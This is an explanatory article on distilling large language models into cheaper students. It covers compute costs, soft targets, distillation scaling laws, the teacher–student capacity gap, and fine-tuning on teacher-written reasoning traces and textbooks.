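# Distillation and the limits of compressing frontier AI capability into cheaper models

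## What distillation is and what it saves

Distillation trains a cheaper AI model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. Those outputs can be probabilities, finished text or graded attempts at a task. The method dates from the 2000s, when researchers wanted to shrink collections of models that were too bulky to deploy. AI companies now use it to make some of the small, fast models they sell alongside their largest ones. Distillation is attractive because a small model costs far less to run per word than a large one, and a student can often keep a good part of the teacher's skill.

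### Language models and what they cost

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand runs.

The model computes the probabilities from its parameters, or weights, which are numbers. A large model has billions or trillions of them. Training sets their values. The training program feeds in real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text, so a lower value is better. Inference is running the trained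 model with its weights fixed.

Researchers count the cost of both in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out two rules of thumb that the field still uses. For a model with N parameters and a training set of D tokens:

- processing one token costs about 2N FLOP;
- training costs about 6ND FLOP.

*CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, gives a short derivation. Each of the N weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass takes 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because it needs gradients for the inputs as well as for the weights, and brings the total to about 6N operations per token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods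 for analysing how models scale, starts from the same factors.

Both rules need some care with current models, many of which are mixtures of experts that send each token through only some of their weights. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on an earlier generation of its models, describes this as a way to separate a model's total capacity from its serving cost per token. For these models, N in the rules means active parameters, the ones a given token passes through, though the computer still has to hold all the others in memory.

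The rules also leave out the computation needed to look back over earlier text, which grows with the length of that text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their models read only 1,024 tokens at a time. In the standard design they describe, the ratio of the omitted computation to the main part is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it). For a model 16,000 wide, the omitted computation is about 1% of the main part at 2,000 tokens of context and 100% at 192,000. An AI agent with a large body of code in its context can therefore require much more than 2N operations per token.

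Now take a model with 1 trillion active parameters and another with 100 billion.

| | 1 trillion active parameters | 100 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Processing one token | 2 × 10¹² FLOP | 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Tokens per second from 10¹⁸ usable FLOP per second | 500,000 | 5 million |
| Training on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The small model handles ten times as many tokens on the same computers, but distilling it also takes compute. Suppose the large model is the teacher and supplies probabilities for all 10 trillion training tokens. The teacher's forward passes use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times as much as the student's own training, and the two together use 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each token that the student later processes in the teacher's place saves 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP, so the savings match the compute used for distillation after about 14 trillion tokens.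 A service that handles a trillion tokens a day reaches that point in two weeks.

That calculation assumes that the student can do the job and uses about as many tokens as the teacher. A small model saves nothing if it writes ten times as much text before it reaches the answer.

### From ensembles to soft targets

In the 2000s a common way to get more accurate predictions was to train many models on the same data and average their answers. Such an ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, since every model has to process every input. *Model Compression*, a 2006 paper by Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil, showed that one small neural network could replace the whole ensemble. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, by Ba and Caruana, later described the procedure, which was to run unlabelled data through the ensemble, record its scores, and train the small network to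 predict them. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate.

More surprisingly, the same small networks usually fell short of that accuracy when trained directly on the original labels. Ba and Caruana saw the effect again in speech recognition. A network with a single hidden layer and about 12 million parameters misidentified 23.1% of speech sounds when trained on the original labels, and 21.6% when trained on the scores of an ensemble whose own error was 18.5%. The network could represent the better solution, but ordinary training had failed to find it. Ba and Caruana concluded that the model size needed to learn something differs from the size needed to represent it, and much of the case for distillation rests on this difference.

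The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean argued that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance that it is a carrot. Ordinary labels omit this information, so Hinton and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities (soft targets) instead of the single correct answer (the hard target).

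For example, suppose a text begins "The child stroked the", the next word is "dog", and the vocabulary has only four words. Two students both give "dog" a probability of 0.60 but divide the remaining 0.40 differently among the other three words.

| | dog | cat | cow | car | Error against the real word | Error against the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text (hard target) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
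| Teacher (soft target) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Student B | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.92 |

Both error columns are cross-entropies. The error against the real word depends only on the probability each student gives "dog", so the two students score the same, and the training signal gives student B no information that people stroke cats more often than cars. The error against the teacher weights every word by the teacher's probability for it, and by this measure student B's error is twice student A's.

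Ordinary text contains the same facts, but spread thinly. A student would have to see this opening about a hundred times, on average, before "car" followed it once, and most passages longer than a few words never recur. In their slides *Dark knowledge*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean say that a hard target carries at most log N bits, where N is here the number of possible answers. That is two bits in the toy case and just under 16 for the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used. A soft target gives a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Most are very close to zero, so Hinton and colleagues flattened the teacher's probabilities before training the student on them.

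Hinton and colleagues' experiments were small by present standards. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned from the large one's soft targets. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network that made 146 errors had none of the usual safeguards against memorising its training data, and soft targets are one such safeguard. Another test gives stronger evidence. They removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its overall bias against answering "3". It had learned about the shape of a 3 entirely from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

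In speech recognition, a model trained on all the data classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly. The same design trained on 3% of the data peaked at 44.5% with hard targets and reached 57.0% with soft targets. Only the student needed less data, since the teacher had been trained on the full set.

Distillation was slow to gain recognition. A conference rejected the 2015 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, and Vinyals moved on to other work. Language models then became larger and more expensive to run. Google introduced a model called BERT in 2018 and soon used it for web searches. A year later, other developers distilled it into the smaller DistilBERT, which businesses and researchers widely adopted.

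### Other ways to make a model cheaper

Distillation is one of several model compression methods, which news reports sometimes treat as the same thing. *Model compression*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, says these methods all work because many weights in large networks contribute little and training uses finer numerical precision than inference needs.

Quantization exploits the spare precision by storing each weight in fewer bits. A trillion weights fill 2 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at 4 bits. The model still performs about 2N operations per token, but it moves less data and, on suitable chips, each operation is cheaper. Pruning targets the idle weights, deleting those whose removal raises the error least. Both methods trim a finished model, whereas distillation trains a separate one, which can differ from the teacher in size and design. A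 developer can then quantize or prune the result. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) treats the student's size and precision as independent choices. Its experiments use students of different sizes from Google's Gemma 4 family and separately vary whether their weights are stored at 4 or 16 bits.

The more serious alternative to distillation is to train a small model for longer. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use go far past that point, training less efficiently to get a small model that costs less to run. Returns diminish, though, and the token counts run into the trillions. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied when distillation beats this approach, using students and teachers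 of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that distillation cannot reach a lower cross-entropy than ordinary training if both have enough data and compute. It reaches a given quality with less compute if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that grows with the student's size, and the teacher either exists already or has other uses. They also observed the capacity gap, in which a stronger teacher eventually produces a worse student.

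The savings from distillation depend on the teacher already existing. In the example above, training the teacher took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who wanted only the small model could use that compute to train it directly on 100 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, if that much good text were available.

### Why large models come with cheaper siblings

A company that sells its largest model has already trained the teacher as a product in its own right. It can distil as many students as it likes, and most of its customers' requests do not need the largest model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) offers Astra for the "hardest projects" and Sol for "everyday work". Astra costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, against $2 and $10 for Sol (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). A still smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, launched in September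 at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Google also sells a range of models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs $1.50 per million tokens and ranks below Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, which Google reserves for long and difficult reasoning (Rojas, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*). Google set Carbon's rates at $4 and $20 from December 1, 2026, double the introductory $2 and $10 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20*).

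The fourfold price gap between Astra and Sol and the eightyfold gap between Astra and Luna don't measure what distillation saves. Prices include profit margins and reflect many kinds of engineering; Franzen reported that OpenAI credited the September price cuts to better inference and caching. Also, not every cheaper model is known to have been distilled. *Gemini 2.5* states that the smaller models in that series, "Flash size and below", learned by distillation, and that the gain in quality justified the extra storage needed for the teacher's probabilities. OpenAI's public description of Sol and Luna is vaguer. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Rolls Out Cheaper GPT-6 Sol & Luna Models*, reported only that they use training methods similar to Astra's, which is consistent with distillation but does not establish it.

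Cheaper models do keep arriving, by whatever mixture of methods, and that raises three questions about frontier models, the most capable ones existing at a given date:

- How quickly does a capability that first appears in a frontier model reach models that cost a tenth or a hundredth as much to run?
- What stays behind? A student can match its teacher on a popular test and still lack rare facts, or fail on long and unfamiliar tasks.
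- How many automated researchers, AI systems doing the work of human AI researchers, can a fixed budget run? By the 2N rule, replacing a trillion-parameter model with a student a tenth its size turns 10,000 running copies into 100,000. Whether the larger workforce gets more research done depends on how much of the work the students can actually do.

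## Training a small model on a large model's probabilities

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A developer can distil at this stage by running the teacher over the same text and training the student on the teacher's soft targets. Researchers have mostly studied which teacher to use and whether distilling works better than training the student on more text.

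### The training signal

Training minimises a weighted average of the student's two cross-entropies, one against the real next token and one against the teacher's probabilities:

loss = (1 − λ) × error against the real token + λ × error against the teacher

Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives pure distillation. In the earlier example, "The child stroked the", a λ of 0.7 gives student A a loss of 0.80 and student B a loss of 1.50, so training now strongly pushes student B to move probability from "car" to "cat".

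A second setting, the temperature τ, controls how concentrated the probabilities are on the top choice. Before comparing the student's probabilities with the teacher's, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales each model's probabilities so that they add up to 1.

| Temperature | dog | cat | cow | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
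| 2 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Raising the temperature to flatten the teacher's probabilities, as Hinton and colleagues did, doesn't seem to help in language pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 and got their best students at 1, whatever the model sizes. Their explanation is that a sentence, unlike a picture with one correct label, can continue in many ways, and the teacher's unaltered probabilities already describe that ambiguity. They also suspect that earlier studies favoured higher temperatures because those studies trained on the same data many times.

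The best value of λ depends on the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues saw little change for any λ above 0.5, except that weak teachers worked better with more real text. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) tried six values for each teacher and generally got better students from a mixture than from pure distillation. Their weakest teachers worked best at about 0.2 and their strongest at about 0.8.

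Storing the large model's probabilities is a practical difficulty. Busbridge and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, so a full set of probabilities takes about 129 kilobytes for each token of text, or roughly 260 petabytes for 2 trillion tokens. Keeping only the 128 largest probabilities cut this by more than 99%, but raised the student's cross-entropy by 0.11 under pure distillation. Giving the loss on real text a 30% weight in training brought the student back to within 0.01 of one trained on the full probabilities.

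### A law for predicting the student's error

Busbridge and colleagues wanted a formula to predict a student's final error before training it. They ran three sets of experiments on English web text, with up to 512 billion training tokens. In one set, they held each teacher fixed and varied the student's size and training tokens. In another, they held the student fixed and varied how they split the teacher's training compute between size and data. In the third, they paired ten teachers with students of five sizes. All the runs used pure distillation at a temperature of 1, and teachers and students trained on different portions of the text.

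They fitted the law to 697 distillation runs. Write T for the teacher's cross-entropy on real text, S for the student's, and U for the cross-entropy the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Then

S = T + a × b × c

where the last three factors, with the fitted coefficients rounded, are:

- a = 1 / T^2.549. This grows as the teacher's error falls, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.
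- b = (1 + (T / 1.315U)^11.1)^−47. This is close to 1 when the teacher is much better than the student could become alone. It drops towards 0 as the teacher gets weaker, since a capable student can copy a weak teacher almost exactly.
- c = (2,243 / N^0.321 + 24,181 / D^0.637)^0.764, where N is the student's number of parameters and D the number of tokens it trains on. Larger students and longer training make it smaller.

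U comes from a separate law for ordinary training, U = 1.220 + (3,355 / N^0.408 + 18,186 / D^0.431)^0.452, where 1.220 is the error that would remain even with unlimited model size and data. Both laws matched the measured errors to within about 1%, even when Busbridge and colleagues fitted them on weaker models and used them to predict stronger ones.

The law depends on the teacher only through its cross-entropy, T. Teachers with equal cross-entropy produced equally good students, even when they differed in size and in how much text they were trained on. A developer can therefore replace a large teacher with a smaller one trained for longer to the same cross-entropy. The smaller teacher takes less compute to run over the student's training text.

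The law also predicts that the benefit of distillation shrinks as training continues. For a student of 198 million parameters trained on 4 billion tokens, it predicts an error of 2.79 with ordinary training and 2.54 with a 7.75-billion-parameter teacher. At 128 billion tokens, the errors are 2.48 and 2.47. At 512 billion, ordinary training is slightly better, at 2.44 against 2.45. The last two differences are smaller than the law's prediction error, but Busbridge and colleagues found the same crossover at every student size they examined, and it came later for larger students. They explain that distillation changes how a student learns but not what its weights can represent. With enough text, ordinary training finds the best solution those weights allow, and distillation does slightly worse unless the teacher is ideal.

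Busbridge and colleagues found that some students had lower error than their teachers, with teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters. This happened when the student was larger than the teacher and had enough training tokens. Training the student even longer on the teacher's outputs raised its error back towards the teacher's. The researchers did not establish why a student can do better than its teacher. The published formula can't reproduce the effect. Since a, b and c are all positive, the student's predicted error, S, is always higher than the teacher's error, T.

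The law has limits as a guide to frontier models. It predicts cross-entropy on web text, which tracked scores on simple English tasks well. But most of the models scored close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about reasoning. The largest model, at 12.6 billion parameters, was also far smaller than the trillion-parameter teacher in the cost example. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these relationships describe training on fixed reference text, so they may not apply to methods in which the student writes the text itself.

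### What one student costs, and what ten cost

Busbridge and colleagues add up the compute for distillation in three parts. By the 2N and 6ND rules, the total is:

6 × student size × student tokens + 2 × teacher size × student tokens + 6 × teacher size × teacher tokens

The first part trains the student, the second produces the teacher's probabilities, and the third trains the teacher. A developer leaves out the third part if the teacher already exists, and the second if someone has already saved its probabilities.

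The table gives the compute, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, for the earlier example of a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters and a student with 100 billion, each trained on 10 trillion tokens. For simplicity, the ten students are all the same size, though a company would more likely make a range of sizes.

| | One student | Ten students, new probabilities for each | Ten students, saved probabilities |
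|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Producing probabilities | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Training the students | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 86 | 320 | 140 |
| Total per student | 86 | 32 | 14 |
| Ordinary training that the same compute would buy per student | 143 trillion tokens | 53 trillion tokens | 23 trillion tokens |

Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training makes better use of compute than distillation whenever all the compute used for the teacher is counted toward a single student. At very large compute budgets, the two methods' results converge. Sharing the teacher among ten students cuts the compute per student by almost two thirds, or by more than four fifths if the developer stores the teacher's probabilities.

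If the teacher is already a product, its training doesn't count toward the total. Each of the ten students then takes 26 units with new probabilities or 8 with saved ones, the same as ordinary training on 43 trillion or 13 trillion tokens. Distillation on 10 trillion tokens is much easier to justify when the alternative is ordinary training on 13 trillion tokens than when it is 143 trillion.

Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2026), in *Distilled Pretraining*, argue that even this accounting underrates distillation. Developers can save a teacher's probabilities during the later part of its own training, or produce them on cheap chips unsuitable for training. They also argue that text is becoming scarcer than compute. A developer who has only 10 trillion good tokens can't train on 143 trillion. To test distillation under that constraint, they trained a teacher of 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion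 tokens, then trained students of 1 billion parameters on the same text, with and without the teacher's probabilities. The distilled student still did better on most standard tests, so its advantage didn't come only from the teacher having seen extra text.

The best choice of teacher also depends on these costs. If the developer has to pay to generate new probabilities but not to train the teacher, the best teacher is fairly small and has been trained for a very long time. If the developer pays for both, the best teacher for a long distillation run is only slightly larger than the student.

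### When a stronger teacher stops helping

The capacity gap is a reason to avoid the largest teacher even when using it costs nothing. The table shows the fitted law's predictions for a 198-million-parameter student trained on 128 billion tokens, with each teacher trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 546 million | 2.52 | 2.54 |
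| 975 million | 2.38 | 2.47 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.25 | 2.45 |
| 2.72 billion | 2.18 | 2.45 |
| 7.75 billion | 2.00 | 2.47 |
| 12.6 billion | 1.94 | 2.48 |

The student does best with a teacher of around 2 billion parameters. With the 12.6-billion-parameter teacher, it does about as well as with ordinary training without a teacher, which gives 2.48. The rise at the bottom of the table is about as large as the law's 1% error, but it also appeared in the trained models.

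A better teacher can produce a worse student. *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) describes a trade-off in which a larger teacher is more accurate, but the student approximates it less well as the capacity gap between them grows. Busbridge and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simple mathematical case. The target is a sum of four patterns, each with a weight of 1, and limits on training hold the overall size of any model's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) to 1.2. A teacher that can represent two of the patterns gives each a weight of 0.85. A teacher that can represent all four has to spread its weight more thinly, at 0.60 each, but its overall error is lower, at 0.80 against 1.43.

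Suppose each teacher has a student that can represent only the first two patterns and copies its teacher's weights for them. The student learns weights of 0.85 and 0.85 from the smaller teacher and 0.60 and 0.60 from the larger one, so its error rises from 1.43 to 1.52 with the larger teacher. The larger teacher is better overall, but it uses part of its capacity for patterns this student can't learn and therefore gives less weight to the first two.

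Which teacher suits a given student is a separate question from whether a student needs some minimum size to hold a skill at all. The amount of data the teacher is trained on matters as well as its parameter count. In a small experiment with simple neural networks, Busbridge and colleagues trained a teacher of fixed size on more data, and past a certain point its students got worse.

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule for finding the best teacher without trying them all. The researchers took teachers of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from two older model families, GPT2 and Pythia, pruned each to several smaller sizes, and distilled the original into the pruned copies. For a student of a given size, results improved as the teacher grew, levelled off and then got worse. The best teacher was consistently about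 2.5 times the size of the student, and a straight line fitted the relationship between the two sizes almost perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues then tried the rule on larger models. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 28.5% on MMLU after learning from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, and 26.8% after learning from a 13-billion-parameter one. On DROP, a reading test, it scored 22.5% with the smaller teacher and 18.9% with the larger. The student did better with the smaller teacher on both tests, which is consistent with the rule, but both MMLU scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

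It seems right that larger students learn best from larger teachers, but the factor of 2.5 probably isn't universal. Zhang and colleagues made each student by cutting down its own teacher, so students of a given size had lost more of their original weights if they came from a larger teacher. That damage may explain some of the decline. Busbridge and colleagues regard the straight line as a special case that appears when all the teachers have the most efficient ratio of size to training data. Even in that case, the best teacher in the table above is about ten times the size of its student.

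### Weak teachers and overtrained ones

Lu and Liu varied teacher size and amount of training separately. They trained 24 teachers, in four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 10 to 300 billion tokens, then distilled each into a 1.7-billion-parameter student using 50 billion tokens. The table shows how much some of these students improved over ordinary training. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so a positive number for perplexity means that the error fell.

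| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training tokens | Perplexity, same kind of text | Perplexity, other kinds of text | Accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 30 billion | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8 billion | 30 billion | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
| 8 billion | 100 billion | +4.2% | +8.9% | +3.2% |
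| 8 billion | 300 billion | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

A teacher with no advantage over the student can still help. In the second row, the teacher was the same size as the student and trained on the same amount of text, and the student improved on every measure. A smaller teacher can also help a larger student. Lu and Liu distilled a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher into an 8-billion-parameter student, training both on 50 billion tokens. The student's perplexity on other kinds of text improved by 4.8% and its benchmark accuracy by 1.8%, although it got slightly worse on the kind of text it had trained on. This could be useful to a company training a new frontier model, because its best available teacher is usually last year's smaller model.

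Strengthening the teacher eventually made the student worse. Of the three training lengths shown for the 8-billion-parameter teacher, 30 billion tokens produced the best student benchmark results and 300 billion the worst.

The evidence for that reversal is stronger on some measures than others. The improvements of 4.3% and 2.8% are relative to an accuracy of about 40%, so they differ by about 0.6 percentage points. In Lu and Liu's tables, one of the pairs of ordinary training runs that differ only in random seed is 0.7 points apart. They also reported the best of six values of λ for each measure, which makes noisy results look better than they are. The drop from 8.9% to 7.2% on other kinds of text is more convincing, because repeated runs there had nearly identical perplexities. Training with the overtrained teacher still worked much better than training without a teacher.

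These results partly support Busbridge and colleagues' claim that only the teacher's cross-entropy matters. On text like the training data, cross-entropy predicted the student's improvement almost regardless of the teacher's size. On other kinds of text it didn't, and small teachers with long training often produced better students than large teachers with lower cross-entropy. Lu and Liu suggest that the small teachers had broader coverage because they trained on more text.

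The capacity gap also appears outside pretraining, though its importance varies. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar limit on how strong a teacher can usefully be when students learn from text they wrote themselves. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) examined training on written reasoning and found that the benefit of a much stronger teacher usually outweighed the effect of the gap on tasks where distillation worked at all.

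### Giving the student more computation

If the student is the bottleneck, a developer could improve the student instead of choosing a weaker teacher. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (Huang, Gu et al., 2026) tests two ways of doing this without adding many parameters. A looped student runs each token through the same layers several times. A recurrent student runs each token through its layers once, but also feeds its final internal state from the previous token into every layer. In an ordinary model, the lower layers don't have access to that high-level result when they process the next token.

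The students had about 0.4 billion parameters, and the teachers had 0.8 to 3.9 billion. The table gives error in bits per byte, a form of cross-entropy that doesn't depend on how the software divides text into tokens.

| Student | No teacher | 0.8 billion | 1.3 billion | 2.0 billion | 2.8 billion | 3.9 billion | Time per token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.896 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.872 | 0.873 | 1.0× |
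| Looped three times | 0.879 | 0.859 | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 2.9× |
| Recurrent | 0.877 | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.851 | 1.1× |

The ordinary and looped students stopped improving with teachers above about 2 billion parameters and then got slightly worse. The recurrent student levelled off without getting worse, reached about the same error as the looped student, and took only 10% longer than the ordinary one to write each token. Another version, which ran one extra hidden step after every token, reached an error of 0.836 with the largest teacher but took 2.3 times as long.

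The reversal is only 0.002 bits per byte, and Huang and colleagues ran each configuration just once. A clearer difference appeared when they distilled longer-trained versions of the models on worked mathematics solutions. As the teacher grew from 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters, the ordinary student's score on GSM8K stayed at about 34%, while the recurrent student's rose from 40.9% to 44.5%. On MATH500, a set of harder competition problems, the ordinary student's score rose from 26.2% to 26.4% and the recurrent student's from 27.8% to 31.4%.

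It is less clear that recurrence makes students better at learning from strong teachers in general. Much of the recurrent model's lead on GSM8K existed before distillation, when the scores were 40.5% and 31.8%. Huang and colleagues also converted an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to the recurrent design. The recurrent version beat the ordinary one with every teacher, but it gained no more from distillation. A 7-billion-parameter teacher raised the recurrent version's GSM8K score by 3.8 points and the ordinary version's by 4.4. Recurrence also makes training slower. Each step of the conversion took about 2.3 times as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

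### More varied answers, weaker copying

Distillation can change what a model is good at even when cross-entropy stays the same. Goyal and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 125 billion tokens, with and without an 8-billion-parameter teacher. On GSM8K, the distilled and ordinary models were about equally likely to solve a problem in a single attempt. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the distilled model solved 27% of the problems at least once and the ordinary model 23%. The distilled model's 16-attempt result was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on twice as much text.

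This is because a model does better over repeated attempts if it spreads its probability over all the plausible answers. Suppose that for a type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B the other 40%. A model that always says A scores 60% however many times it tries. A model that picks A or B at random scores only 50% on its first attempt, but 75% within two attempts and 94% within four. To do well over many attempts, a model needs a good estimate of how likely each answer is, and soft targets supply this directly. In the simplified case that Goyal and colleagues analyse, a student with a perfect teacher needs to see a word only once to learn the probability of every possible next word. With ordinary training, a model has to see the word many times, and the number grows with the number of possible next words.

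Soft targets have no such advantage when only one continuation is right, such as when a model has to repeat a name from earlier in a document. Real text gives the correct token with certainty, while an imperfect teacher gives some probability to wrong tokens, which adds noise. Goyal and colleagues found that this slows the formation of induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Much of a model's ability to learn from material in its context depends on these heads.

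When teacher and student trained on the same 1 trillion tokens, the distilled student did worse than one trained without distillation at finding a fact buried in a long text and at answering from a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training. With less training text, the distilled student was still ahead on these tasks, probably because its teacher had trained on more examples of copying. Commercial students often learn from teachers that trained on far more data, so the harm may be smaller in practice.

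Goyal and colleagues partly fixed the problem by dropping the teacher's probabilities for the 15% of tokens where the teacher was most certain and training only on the real text there. This recovered some of the lost performance on both tasks without lowering standard benchmark scores. Dropping the probabilities for 30% of tokens did not improve copying further and lowered the benchmark scores.

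## Training on text and reasoning that a stronger model wrote

Distillation in pretraining needs the teacher's probabilities for every token. A simpler method uses only text that the teacher wrote. Developers apply it in fine-tuning, a later stage in which they train a pretrained model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples.

### From prompt to training example

The procedure has four steps:

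1. Choose prompts, such as mathematics problems with known answers.
2. Have the teacher answer each prompt, once or several times, writing out a reasoning trace (the intermediate text before its final answer).
3. Run a verifier over the final answers and discard the traces that end in a wrong one. For mathematics, the verifier compares the answer with the known one. For code, it runs the program on test cases.
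4. Fine-tune the student to write the remaining traces and answers itself.

The last step is ordinary training on text, with the usual cross-entropy as the error, except that the teacher wrote the text.

Training a student on the teacher's text doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher can be a model that another company, even a competitor, sells as an online service. It also works when the teacher and student divide text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* gives these as the two reasons most distillation of written reasoning uses text alone.

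Training on the teacher's text leaves out the probabilities the teacher gave to words it didn't write. In the earlier example, "The child stroked the", students A and B have the same error whenever the teacher writes "dog". Their errors differ only when the teacher writes another word, such as "cat", where they are 1.20 and 4.61. Many samples from the same context would make up for the missing probabilities, but a long trace almost never repeats a context. The student also trains only on text the teacher would write, so training doesn't correct the mistakes the student typically makes. Methods in which the teacher grades the student's own writing are meant to correct them.

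### Copying style in 2023

Early results were discouraging. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge and coding, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

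The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data from ChatGPT | 7-billion-parameter student | 13-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The crowd workers were largely responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

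The drop from 17 to 10 probably overstates the harm, because the test accepts only exact answers and a model trained on conversation may give the right name within a longer answer. Still, there is no sign that the broad conversations added knowledge. Using a larger base model (the model before fine-tuning) helped far more than adding ChatGPT text. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them. They also found that copying one narrow skill was much easier than copying ChatGPT as a whole.

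### Textbooks on demand

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) had more success with a narrow skill, writing code, by having the teacher write lessons instead of conversation. *Textbooks Are All You Need* describes their 1.3-billion-parameter model, phi-1. Its training text included 6 billion tokens of web text filtered for educational value and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote.

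Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. *Dr. Boot* (2025) reproduces a comparison table in which GPT-3.5 scored 47% and GPT-4 scored 67%. A 16-billion-parameter model trained on 577 billion tokens scored 29.3%. Phi-1 therefore outscored GPT-3.5, which wrote its lessons, though on the kind of task that its exercises covered.

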